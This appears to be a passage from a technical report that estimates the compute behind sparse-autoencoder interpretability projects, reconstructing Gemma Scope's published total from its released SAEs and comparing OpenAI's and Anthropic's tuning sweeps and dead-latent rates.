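The other approach is to store each vector less precisely. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, saved one set of activations from GPT-2 small, compressed copies of it in different ways and trained an SAE on each. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 32 made the cache about eight times smaller. With a simple 4-bit format, only 16% of the original SAE's latents had a close match in the new one, compared with 23% when Yeung kept the data unchanged and trained from a different random seed. Rescaling each coordinate of the vectors before compression raised the figure to 38% with no increase in file size. The better 4-bit format therefore changed the latents less than a new seed did, at least in training runs far shorter than those behind the large releases.

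Saving activations also takes time. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compared saving with recomputing for cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the outputs of several layers at once. The cache had to be written only once, so saving became faster than recomputing after each activation had been used a certain number of times. The cache for a 1B model and 300 million tokens would have taken about 20 TB, but compression reduced it to about 4 TB.

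### What another run costs

When a team is still choosing its settings, caching the activations on disk means that each extra run uses only the SAE's own compute. Without a cache, the team may have to run the subject model again. For an 8B model with full passes, the dense estimates imply that this multiplies the compute for an extra run by 11 with 32,000 latents and by 3.5 with 128,000 latents.

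Suppose a team makes ten training runs of equal length to arrive at one 32,000-latent SAE. If it caches the activations, it generates them once and trains ten SAEs, which takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in total for each token of a run's length. Regenerating the activations for every run takes 1.76 × 10¹¹ FLOP, 5.5 times as much. The team would report the same figure in both cases if it counted only SAE training.

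Regenerating the activations for each run also makes savings in the SAE's own compute a smaller share of the total. Sparse kernels can reduce the training compute of this SAE to a sixth, but when each run includes a full pass of the subject model, they reduce the total by less than 8%. The same limit applies to an architecture that needs less compute per run. But if an architecture needs fewer tuning runs, regeneration increases the saving, because each avoided run would have included a pass of the subject model.

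A team without a cache can avoid some of this by training several SAEs at once on one stream of activations, if they all fit in memory, but it must choose all the settings before the stream starts. This is easy with TopK, where the team can plan a sweep over k in advance. It is harder when the team adjusts a sparsity penalty based on the previous run's L0, because each adjustment needs activations that the team has already discarded.

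## Gemma Scope: what the published total covers

Google DeepMind has published two figures for the compute behind Gemma Scope. In the paper, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they used "over 20%" of the training compute of GPT-3. On the company's blog, on 31 July 2024, they put the figure at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the subject models. They gave no FLOP total in either place and didn't list the runs they had counted. But the paper gives widths, locations and token counts for the released SAEs, so an outsider can estimate how much compute those SAEs needed and how much of the total that leaves for tuning.

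### The two percentages in FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) estimates GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. "Over" a fifth of that is more than 6.28 × 10²² FLOP.

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, for the same reason that training an SAE does. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives the 9B model's size as 9.24 billion parameters and its training data as 8 trillion tokens, so training it took an estimated 4.44 × 10²³ FLOP. The blog's figure of 15% therefore comes to roughly 6.65 × 10²² FLOP.

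The two results differ by 6%, which rounding could fully explain. A total of 6.65 × 10²² FLOP would be 21% of GPT-3's, which is consistent with "over 20%".

The estimate for Gemma 2 9B includes the model's embedding matrix, which has about 0.9 billion parameters, because the model also multiplies by this matrix at the end to score every possible next token. Some FLOP counts leave embeddings out because looking up a token's vector takes no multiplication. Without the embeddings, 15% would be 6.0 × 10²² FLOP, slightly below the paper's minimum, so including them also fits the paper better.

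The blog's figure excludes "compute for generating distillation labels". Google trained Gemma 2 9B partly to match a larger model's predictions, which required running that larger model over the training text. If, for illustration, the larger model had 27 billion parameters, this would have taken another 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and including it would lower Gemma Scope's share from 15% to about 8%. The exclusion affects only the compute of Gemma 2 9B, so it doesn't show which SAE runs Google DeepMind counted.

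### Rebuilding the total from the released SAEs

The release has 457 configurations, each a combination of subject model, location and width. Most come from training on every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers), at three sites per layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the feed-forward part of the layer), and the residual stream (the running total to which each part of the model adds its output). The 457 also include 26 transcoders for the 2B model.

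At the MLP and residual sites, the vectors have the subject model's own width, which is 2,304 numbers for the 2B model, 3,584 for the 9B and 4,608 for the 27B. The attention SAEs are different. Lieberum and colleagues joined the outputs of the separate heads end to end, before the model mixes them, so the length is the number of heads times the size of each. That is 8 × 256 = 2,048 for the 2B model and 16 × 256 = 4,096 for the 9B. (Using the model's width everywhere would lower the total by only 2%.)

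The table applies the dense estimate, 12dMT, to one SAE per configuration. All the FLOP figures are this report's own estimates. The row for other widths covers SAEs with 32,768, 262,144 and 524,288 latents, plus 131,072 on the 2B model and 65,536 on the 9B, each at a single layer.

| Subject model | SAE width | Configurations | Tokens per SAE | Estimated FLOP, one SAE each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
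| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 104 | 4 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 78 | 8 billion | 1.09 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,048,576 | 3 | 16 billion | 1.39 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 126 | 4 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 126 | 8 billion | 5.95 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,048,576 | 3 | 16 billion | 2.16 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Other widths | 8 | 8 billion | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |
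| Gemma 2 27B | 131,072 | 3 | 8 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 16,384 and 131,072 | 6 | 4 or 8 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | | 457 | | 1.20 × 10²² |

Half of the compute went to the 126 SAEs of width 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B. Another 30% went to six SAEs with a million latents each. The narrowest width accounts for 233 configurations, more than half of the total, but took less than 5% of the compute.

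The total of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP is about a fifth of the published figure, mostly because it counts one SAE per configuration. Each configuration has several SAEs at different sparsity levels, over 2,000 in all. With five levels per configuration, the estimate rises to 6.0 × 10²² FLOP, and most of the gap disappears. The missing four-fifths should therefore not be attributed to tuning and other development work, even though it is close to the development share that Morrison and colleagues found for Olmo 3.

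### Counting the sparsity levels

The remaining gap is small enough that the exact number of levels matters, but the paper doesn't give that number. Google released the SAEs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where each one has a folder named after its L0, so readers can count the levels.

Gemma Scope seems to have six SAEs per site and layer at width 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B, the row with half the compute. At this width, Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-mlp* has six folders at layer 28, with L0 from 15 to 425, and *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* has six at layer 36, with L0 from 10 to 180. File sizes suggest the same number for the attention SAEs. In 32-bit precision, an attention SAE of this width takes up about 4.3 gigabytes, and one with 16,384 latents about 0.54. In *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att*, the layer 24 folder is 29 gigabytes, the size of six of each, and the layer 9 folder is 28.5 gigabytes, which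 matches six wide SAEs and five narrow ones.

Five levels are more common elsewhere. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* has five for width 65,536 at layer 5, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-mlp* has five for width 16,384 at layer 22, and the instruction-tuned SAEs in *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* have five at layer 9. The million-latent SAEs are an exception, with six levels at layer 12 in *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*.

A folder is not always a separate training run. An earlier version of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* had layer 2 folders for L0 values of 141 and 142, from two different uploads. The two folders probably hold the same SAE, or two versions of it. That version also had a "canonical" folder, which Google later deleted and which was presumably a copy of one of the others. The paper's list of configurations also omits some runs, such as the experimental SAEs on the model's embeddings in the same repository.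 And layer 20 of the 9B model has eight L0 levels at width 131,072 in *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, perhaps because Google DeepMind trained extra SAEs there to study the effect of width. None of this changes the total much. The two extra SAEs at layer 20 would add less than 0.2%.

If there are six levels for the 131,072-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and the million-latent SAEs on the 2B model, and five for all the others, the estimate becomes 6.73 × 10²² FLOP. This is 21.4% of GPT-3's training compute and 15.2% of Gemma 2 9B's, which matches both published statements almost exactly.

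The fit depends on whether a handful of layers are typical of all 42. If half the locations in the largest row had five levels instead of six, the estimate would be 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, still just over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. If every configuration in the release had six levels, the estimate would be 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 16% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

Performing 6.73 × 10²² FLOP on TPUv3s would take about 300,000 chip-hours at the 50.8% utilization quoted for a single optimized step. This is a conversion rather than an estimate of the hours used, because Lieberum and colleagues trained some of the SAEs, especially the widest, on the newer TPUv5p.

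### How much is left for tuning

The table shows what remains of each version of the published total after subtracting the released runs. The first row assumes 4.4 levels, which is roughly 2,000 SAEs divided by 457 configurations. The percentages are shares of the published total.

| Sparsity levels per configuration | Estimated FLOP for released runs | Left from 6.28 × 10²² | Left from 6.65 × 10²² |
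|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 5.27 × 10²² | 1.01 × 10²² (16%) | 1.38 × 10²² (21%) |
| 5 | 5.99 × 10²² | 0.29 × 10²² (5%) | 0.66 × 10²² (10%) |
| 5.5 | 6.59 × 10²² | Nothing | 0.06 × 10²² (1%) |
| 5 or 6, following the repositories | 6.73 × 10²² | Nothing | Nothing |

The 4.4 row is probably wrong because it is based on reading "over 2,000" as exactly 2,000, and the folders described above have at least five levels each. In the other rows, between zero and a tenth of the total is left over. If Google DeepMind counted the compute for generating the activations, an estimated 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, this remainder would also have to cover it.

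The remainder may be so small because Google DeepMind added up only the runs it released, in which case its tuning could have been any size, or because it counted everything and did little tuning. The paper doesn't make clear which. "We used" could cover the whole project, but on the blog the sentence follows a remark about how much computing power it took to train so many SAEs, which suggests that the total covers only the SAEs themselves.

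The close match with the released runs makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. A total for the released runs is also easier to produce, because it can be calculated from a list of the final SAEs, while a total for the whole project requires records of every run. But the numbers aren't precise enough to rule out the second explanation. "About 15%" might be rounded to the nearest 5%, so the true share could be as high as 17.5%, or 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. The released runs account for 6.73 × 10²² FLOP, which would leave about 13% of that larger total for tuning.

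The result also depends on whether Google DeepMind counted 12dMT or 10dMT. With 10dMT, the released runs come to 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, and between 11% and 16% is left over. The team's utilization figure suggests 12dMT, though the team may have used a different formula for the headline figure.

Google DeepMind did not calculate the published total by multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed, unless it left out half of the released runs. At about 50% utilization, that method would roughly double the figure for the released runs, to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 30% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, which is too far from the published "about 15%".

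Gemma Scope can't be used as evidence that a large SAE project needs little tuning. The low remainder would support that conclusion only if the published total included the tuning, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

### Why dividing by 400 gives the wrong answer

In one passage, Lieberum and colleagues give the number of SAEs (more than 400), latents (more than 30 million) and parameters (hundreds of billions), along with the compute. The estimates in the middle columns suggest that these figures don't all describe the same set of SAEs.

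| Quantity | One sparsity level | All sparsity levels | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 457 | About 2,400 | More than 400 |
| Latents | 34 million | 190 million | More than 30 million |
| Parameters | 220 billion | 1.3 trillion | Hundreds of billions |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | 6.3 to 6.7 × 10²² FLOP |

The first three published figures are consistent with counting a single sparsity level, while the compute figure is consistent with counting all sparsity levels. A footnote to the figure of 400 SAEs gives the larger count of over 2,000, but the blog post doesn't include it, and people who quote the headline numbers can easily leave it out.

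Dividing 6.28 × 10²² FLOP by 400 gives 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per SAE. The average over all the released SAEs is closer to 2.8 × 10¹⁹, so the division overstates the average more than fivefold. Dividing the same total by the number of latents also overstates the compute per latent.

This kind of error could make a new architecture look much better than it is. Suppose a team trains an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B for 8 billion tokens, exactly as Google DeepMind did. This takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Compared with the "average" of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the team would appear to have reduced compute by a factor of 3.5.

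With 16,384 latents and 4 billion tokens, the false saving would be 56-fold. Most of this comes from the wide range of SAE sizes in the release, which means that even the correct average describes few of them. The largest runs used almost 450 times as much compute as the smallest, and the median configuration took about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, an eighth of the mean. Anyone who wants a baseline from Gemma Scope should calculate it for the width, site and token count being compared.

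### The tuning that the paper mentions

Lieberum and colleagues mention several kinds of tuning without giving the number of runs or the compute for any of them.

The bandwidth ε, which controls how JumpReLU estimates its missing gradient, was chosen through sweeps "across multiple layers and sites". When ε was too low, the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs were not sparse. Some of the sweep runs therefore produced unusable SAEs, and these are tuning runs by any definition.

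The compute for such a sweep depends heavily on the model and the number of latents. A hypothetical sweep that tested five values of ε at three sites in each of three layers would take 45 full-length runs. On Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents, it would use about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3% of the published total. On Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, it would use 27 times less, or about 0.1% of the total. Shorter runs would reduce both figures, and the paper's description is consistent with either sweep.

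The team reduced tuning by rescaling the activations at every site to the same average size, so that the same ε and sparsity coefficient λ would work reasonably well across layers. They then used one value of ε and one learning rate for every SAE in the release. Without the rescaling, activations at different sites can differ in size by orders of magnitude, and the team might have had to retune these settings for many of the 42 layers.

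The sparsity levels may not have required much searching either. Lieberum and colleagues swept λ, and they don't seem to have aimed for particular L0 values. At width 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B, the six L0 values in the repositories are 15, 26, 47, 91, 189 and 425 for the MLP at layer 28, but 10, 17, 30, 51, 93 and 180 for the residual stream at layer 36. The team probably ran much the same list of λ values at each site and accepted the resulting L0. If so, nearly every run in the sweep gave a usable SAE.

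Because the team had saved the activations, it could also retrain SAEs at any time. How often it did so is unknown, but the published total can include little retraining, because the released runs already use nearly all of it. Retraining the 131,072-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 9B at all six sparsity levels would take 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than half of the published total. Retraining them at just one sparsity level would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 9%. If the team discarded and retrained a large part of the suite, or lost that much work to crashes, the published total almost certainly leaves out the lost compute.

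An accidental release revealed some other tuning. The paper gives the learning rate as 7 × 10⁻⁵ "across all training runs" and doesn't explain how the team chose it. But in *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5*, a proposed change to one of the Hugging Face repositories, Aric asked Google to remove SAEs with other learning rates. A commenter in the discussion wrote that these "were not meant to be released in the first place". Google accepted the change some months after the original upload. Aric's earlier request, *Delete layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_427*, identifies one of them, an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 427.

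So Google DeepMind did train SAEs at more than one learning rate, and "all training runs" must mean all the runs it intended to release. The discussion adds that the mistake affected only the feature-splitting suite. This is a set of SAEs on one layer, with six widths from 16,384 to 524,288, that lets researchers see how latents split into more specific ones as width grows. Training one SAE at each width on Gemma 2 9B, at a single alternative learning rate, would take an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.6% of the published total. Training at six sparsity levels per width would raise this to about 3%. These estimates cover one hypothetical test and exclude any other learning rates or layers the team may have tried.

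Choosing JumpReLU involved further runs, but those belong to an earlier project. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already compared JumpReLU with TopK and with Gated SAEs, an older Google DeepMind design, and Lieberum and colleagues reproduce some of the results. For those results, raters judged SAEs with 131,072 latents from all three sites at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. If each SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, the TopK and Gated versions would have taken about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP at one sparsity level, or 1.4% of the Gemma Scope total. The full comparison took more compute because it needed several sparsity levels. Gemma Scope benefited from that work, but a total for the release could reasonably exclude the compute for it, just as users of JumpReLU today don't count the compute Google DeepMind spent inventing it.

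## OpenAI and Anthropic: scaling studies and learning-rate sweeps

Outsiders can estimate the compute used for Gemma Scope because Google DeepMind worked on open models and published the width and token count of its SAEs. They cannot do the same for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAEs or Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. However, both teams explain that they chose their settings by training many small SAEs, fitting curves to the results, and extrapolating to the large runs. Readers can use those descriptions to estimate how the compute for the search compares with the compute for the largest run, even without a FLOP total for either.

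### Why outsiders can't calculate a total

The dense estimate of 12dMT for OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE can only be expressed as a multiple of d, the length of GPT-4's activation vectors, because OpenAI has not published d. Anthropic has disclosed even less about its SAEs, giving the width but neither d nor the number of tokens. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off certain plots for safety and competitive reasons. They chose the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent run to minimize loss within a fixed compute budget, but did not publish the number of steps, the budget or a compute total.

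Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from the month before the Sonnet paper, comes closest to giving a token count. It suggests 200,000 steps as a reasonable default, with 2,048 or 4,096 tokens per step. The larger batch gives 819 million tokens in total. Training the 34-million-latent SAE on that many tokens would have taken an estimated 3.3 × 10¹⁷ × d FLOP, about 4% of the dense estimate for OpenAI's largest SAE at equal d. But the team also varied the number of steps according to its scaling laws, so the real figure could be many times higher.

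Gao and colleagues plot one of their series against compute, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The axis labels run from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. Readers can compare runs on this scale but can't convert the values to FLOP, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's pretraining compute.

OpenAI also reports a 10% compute figure that measures the quality of the SAE's reconstructions, not the compute used to train it. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

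| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation vectors | Withheld | Withheld for GPT-4 |
| Width of the largest SAE | 34 million | 16 million |
| Tokens in the largest run | Not given | 40 billion |
| Compute for any run | Not given | A fraction of GPT-4's pretraining, for one series |
| Learning rates tested | "A narrow range" | Seven at each of six widths, in one plot |
| Total for the project | Not given | Not given |

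### Anthropic's sweeps

A scaling law for SAEs is a curve that predicts the result of a large run from smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues first ran what they called a "thorough sweep" over width and training steps, keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed. Compute is proportional to width times steps, so a wide SAE trained briefly can use as much compute as a narrow one trained for longer. For each compute budget, the team looked for the width and number of steps that gave the lowest loss.

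The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, meaning each doubling reduced it by about the same percentage. The best width and number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. The team warned that this last trend might change at higher budgets.

The team then tested different learning rates at several compute budgets, using the best width and number of steps for each. The best learning rate fell as the budget rose, again roughly as a power law, and the team extended that trend to choose rates for the larger runs.

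The paper also describes a sweep over a narrow range of learning rates, from which the team picked the one with the lowest loss. It isn't clear whether this is the same sweep or a further one at full size. The difference in compute could be larger than everything else in the search. Extrapolating the learning rate would have required no extra full-size runs, but if the team trained the 34-million-latent SAE at three learning rates and kept the best, it trained two more SAEs of that size that it never reported.

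Templeton and colleagues report three final runs and describe the kinds of tuning runs behind them, but not how many there were. As a hypothetical example, suppose each compute budget in the search is four times the last, and at each budget the team tests five combinations of width and training steps and then four learning rates. With nine runs per budget, the whole search uses 12 times its largest budget. If that budget was a quarter of the final run's, the search took 3 times as much compute as the final run. The ratio falls to 0.75 if it was a sixteenth, and to 0.19 if it was a sixty-fourth. How far the team extrapolated therefore affects the ratio more than the exact number of combinations it tested.

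The training schedule also affects how much compute is needed. Anthropic recommended reducing the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of a run. With this schedule, an SAE halfway through a long run is not equivalent to a finished SAE from a run half as long, so testing several lengths requires several runs. With a constant learning rate, as in most of OpenAI's experiments, a single long run can also provide results for every shorter length. If the lengths in a sweep double each time, separate runs need up to twice as much compute as the single long run.

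On the other hand, the search may not have needed many points. In some cases described in the notes, the team halved the width and trained for twice as long, which takes the same compute, and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. If the best combination is only slightly better than its neighbors, a coarse sweep can find a good one. However, L0 fell by 30% in those cases, so two SAEs with nearly the same loss and compute can still differ substantially in sparsity.

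### Anthropic's other runs

A project total would also have to include runs outside these sweeps. The April 2024 notes describe an earlier scaling study on the third layer of a four-layer language model. The team cautioned that the details were likely to vary with the model and layer, and that tuning the learning rate jointly with width and steps might change the trends. These caveats are a good reason to repeat the study on Sonnet, which would have taken far more compute because a larger model has longer activation vectors.

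According to the list of contributions in the Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues also regularly ran a standard set of baseline SAEs to compare experiments against and to catch accidental regressions in the code. They credit improvements in the algorithm to "many experiments". Before settling on the residual stream, they checked that SAEs worked there, rather than on MLP activations, for Sonnet's architecture.

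Most of these runs were probably small. Anthropic tested changes to its training method across several sparsity coefficients, widths and model sizes, and generally looked for changes that consistently reduced the loss by at least 1%. The notes report nine runs on one- and four-layer models, each with 131,072 latents and 200,000 steps. At equal vector length and number of steps, nine such runs take about 3.5% of the compute of one 34-million-latent run. In practice they would take less, because small models usually have shorter vectors. A team could try dozens of changes this way before using as much compute as its largest run, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many it tried.

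### OpenAI's two series

Gao and colleagues ran two kinds of scaling study because they weren't sure which was right for SAEs. The first, L(C), follows Anthropic's approach and finds the lowest reconstruction error for a given amount of compute, whether or not training has converged. The second, L(N), trains each SAE until the error has almost stopped falling, which gives the best result their method can reach at each width.

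Gao and colleagues called the first approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People train SAEs for their latents, and a wider SAE can more easily reach a lower error without having better latents. Lower loss is a more suitable goal for language models, which people train for their predictions. Training an SAE to convergence, however, uses a lot of compute for small improvements late in the run, so they recommended stopping somewhere between the two.

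Their fitted curve for the error in the first series is the sum of a constant, 0.09 on their scale, that no amount of compute removes and a term proportional to compute raised to the power −0.084. Doubling compute reduces the second term by about 6%, and halving that term takes an estimated 3,800 times as much compute.

In the second series, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew with the width n, roughly as n^0.6 for SAEs on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for those on GPT-4. Compute per token is also proportional to n, so the compute needed to train a GPT-4 SAE to convergence grows as about n^1.65, or about 3.1 times for each doubling of the width.

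Like Anthropic, the team tested learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to larger ones. The highest rate at which training converged was proportional to 1/√n. The best rate for the converged series was about four times lower than for the other series, so a sweep for one doesn't directly give the right rate for the other.

Both series involved more than one run per width. The plot of converged SAEs on GPT-4 has curves for five values of k, from 32 to 512. Another study repeated the width series on a family of smaller models built like GPT-4 and found that larger subject models need wider SAEs to reach the same error. The team also tested batch sizes, optimizer settings and weight averaging, and in several cases found little benefit from further tuning. Many of these tests used GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have only 768 numbers, so they took much less compute than similar runs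 on GPT-4. The team also ran baseline grids for rival architectures.

### The search compared with the largest run

The exponent of 1.65 allows a rough estimate of how much compute a search takes. Suppose a team trains SAEs to convergence at a series of widths, each double the last. The second-widest takes 2^−1.65, or 0.32, of the compute of the widest. The next takes 0.10, then 0.03, and so on. All the smaller runs together come to

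$$0.32 + 0.10 + 0.03 + \dots = \frac{2^{-1.65}}{1 - 2^{-1.65}} \approx 0.47$$

of the largest run. If the team tests four learning rates at every smaller width and extrapolates to choose a single rate for the largest, the search takes about 1.9 times as much compute as the largest run. Someone who reported only that run would leave out about two-thirds of the total.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

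| Assumption changed | Search compute, relative to the largest run |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| One learning rate at each smaller width | 0.47 |
| Seven learning rates at each smaller width | 3.3 |
| Four learning rates at the largest width too | 4.9 |
| Five values of k for every smaller run | 9.4 |
| Widths rise by a factor of four, not two | 0.45 |
| Tokens rise in proportion to width | 1.3 |
| Every run uses the same number of tokens | 4.0 |
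| Tuning runs stop a quarter of the way to convergence | 0.47 |
| The largest run stops halfway to convergence | 3.7 |
| The widest tuning run has a sixteenth of the largest width | 0.06 |

Testing more learning rates or sparsity levels increases the search's share of total compute. Larger gaps between widths and shorter tuning runs reduce it. A high token exponent also reduces it, because the largest run then uses so many more tokens than the others that it accounts for most of the total. The smaller runs account for more of the total when every run uses the same number of tokens.

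The last two rows both apply to OpenAI, and they have opposite effects on how large the search looks relative to the final run. Gao and colleagues stopped the 16-million-latent run before it converged, which makes the search look larger by comparison. But their plot of converged SAEs on GPT-4 only includes widths below a million latents, so those runs were much smaller than the final one. Their other series reaches about 10 million latents, but those runs may have been short.

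These ratios leave out the compute used to generate activations. If activations are saved, the search can reuse them, so including generation in the total makes the search's share smaller. If they are not saved, each run has to generate its own, and that compute grows only with the number of tokens, or as n^0.65. The smaller runs, at four learning rates each, would then need about 7 times as much generation as the largest run. For a model the size of GPT-4, generation could be most of the search's compute. Anthropic probably avoided regenerating activations, since Templeton and colleagues describe collecting them, shuffling them and then streaming them into training.

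### A sweep with published token counts

The estimate can be checked against a real sweep using a plot in the conference version of OpenAI's paper. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs at six widths and seven learning rates, and the plot gives the number of tokens each took to converge. In the table, compute is estimated as width times tokens, relative to the longest run at the largest width. This calculation assumes that the rows with more tokens belong to the wider SAEs, as the team's scaling law implies.

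| Width | Tokens to convergence | Estimated compute for all seven runs |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 2.0 to 7.9 billion | 4.13 |
| 32,768 | 1.7 to 4.0 billion | 1.22 |
| 16,384 | 1.2 to 4.0 billion | 0.55 |
| 8,192 | 1.0 to 2.3 billion | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0.6 to 1.1 billion | 0.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.9 to 1.3 billion | 0.03 |
| Total | | 6.2 |

At the lowest learning rate, the five smaller runs together used 0.43 times as much compute as the largest, close to the formula's 0.47. At the other rates, the ratio was between 0.40 and 0.75. Across all seven rates, the smaller widths used 2.0 times as much compute as the longest run, compared with the formula's 3.3. The formula's figure is higher because it assumes that runs take equally long at every learning rate, whereas runs at higher rates converged sooner.

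Two-thirds of the compute went to the widest SAEs, because the team tested all seven learning rates on them too. A researcher who wanted only one SAE with 65,536 latents could have tested the rates at smaller widths and trained the large one once, for about half the compute.

The whole grid is small, however, compared with the 16-million-latent run, which had about 250 times as many latents as the grid's widest SAE and used five times as many tokens as its longest run. If both used activations of the same length, all 42 grid runs together took about 0.5% of the larger run's compute. Gao and colleagues don't name the subject model for this plot, and if it was GPT-2 small, the percentage is much lower. The sweep therefore takes a large share of the compute in a project that stops at 65,536 latents, but a negligible share in one that extrapolates to 16 million.

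Extrapolating the learning rate from smaller runs saves compute but risks getting the rate wrong. If the 1/√n rule holds, the learning rate for 16 million latents should be about 16 times lower than for 65,536. If the true exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the extrapolated rate would be too low by a factor of 1.7. A team can discover such an error only in the large run, which takes the most compute to repeat. Gao and colleagues say their individual fits were noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the learning-rate sweeps were coarse and the number of tokens to convergence depended on the rate.

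The grid also gives a rough idea of how far the largest run was from convergence. Extending the token counts for 65,536 latents with the n^0.65 rule gives between 74 and 290 billion tokens for 16 million latents, depending on the learning rate. The actual run used 40 billion, so the converged run its developers would have liked for their series may have taken 2 to 7 times as much compute. This again assumes that GPT-4 was the subject model in the plot.

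### Dead latents

Dead latents use compute even in runs that finish. In dense training, each one uses as much compute as a live latent, and with sparse kernels it uses nearly as much.

The share of dead latents rose steeply with width in Anthropic's SAEs and stayed low in OpenAI's largest one.

| SAE | Dead | Live latents | Latents trained for each live one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.02 |
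| Anthropic, 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, 16 million | 7% | 15 million | 1.08 |

Anthropic's widest SAE is twice as wide as OpenAI's but has fewer live latents. The average compute per live latent also understates the compute needed for the last ones added. Going from 4 million to 34 million latents added about 29 million latents but only about 9 million live ones, or one for every 3.3 added. If the wider SAE also trained for longer, the compute for each additional live latent rose even faster.

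If all the dead latents were useless from the start, 65% of the 34-million-latent run's compute was wasted. The true share is probably lower, because Templeton and colleagues counted dead latents at the end of training, and some may have helped with reconstruction before they stopped activating.

An earlier post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread blamed the L1 penalty for "killing off features before they find a useful direction". In April 2024, Anthropic wrote that fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training, so the team had stopped using special methods to revive them. It had reached widths in the single-digit millions "without issues". A month later, it reported that 35% of the latents were dead in a 4-million-latent autoencoder trained on Sonnet. The team had found a good learning rate for the large run from small ones, but couldn't adequately predict from them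 how many latents would die.

Gao and colleagues had evidence about dead latents at a scale of 2 million latents. In their tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Adding an auxiliary loss and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder together solved most of the problem. The auxiliary loss adds 10% to compute, a small increase if it prevents more than half of the latents from dying. Anthropic's SAEs already had the matching encoder and decoder, so that measure alone wasn't enough on Sonnet.

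Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later training method with two countermeasures against dead latents. A small extra penalty gives inactive latents a gradient, and the starting biases make about 10,000 latents active on each token at first. The team found the penalty "extremely helpful" but gave no new percentage of dead latents. They still used scaling laws to set the learning rate and number of steps, and they hadn't tested every choice separately. The new method also has more settings than the old one, so tuning may use some of the compute saved in each run.

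### Compute per live latent

The dense formula gives about 34dT FLOP per live latent for Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE and 13dT for OpenAI's. Anthropic's would have used 2.7 times as much compute per live latent if d and T were the same for both, but there is no reason to think they were.

Published information doesn't rule out either ranking of the two SAEs by compute per live latent, and the number of training tokens alone could reverse the order. With equal d, Anthropic's SAE took less compute per live latent than OpenAI's if it trained on fewer than about 15 billion tokens. If it trained on Anthropic's default of 819 million, it took about 1/18 as much, or about a third as much after accounting for OpenAI's sparse kernels and auxiliary loss.

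Even with the missing numbers, the comparison wouldn't show which method is better. The SAEs come from different models and from layers at different depths. A latent counts as live if it activates just once in 10 million tokens, so a live latent isn't necessarily interpretable. Gao and colleagues wrote that many activations of their latents, especially on GPT-4, did not yet correspond clearly enough to a single concept. Their auxiliary loss also works directly on latents that would otherwise count as dead, so it might increase the number of live latents more than it improves the SAE.

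The ratio is more useful within a single project. A team that trains two SAEs on the same activations for the same number of tokens can use it to decide whether extra width is worth the compute.

### The cost of finding every feature

Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with twelve million live latents on Sonnet, but it missed many of the model's features. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in the model. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

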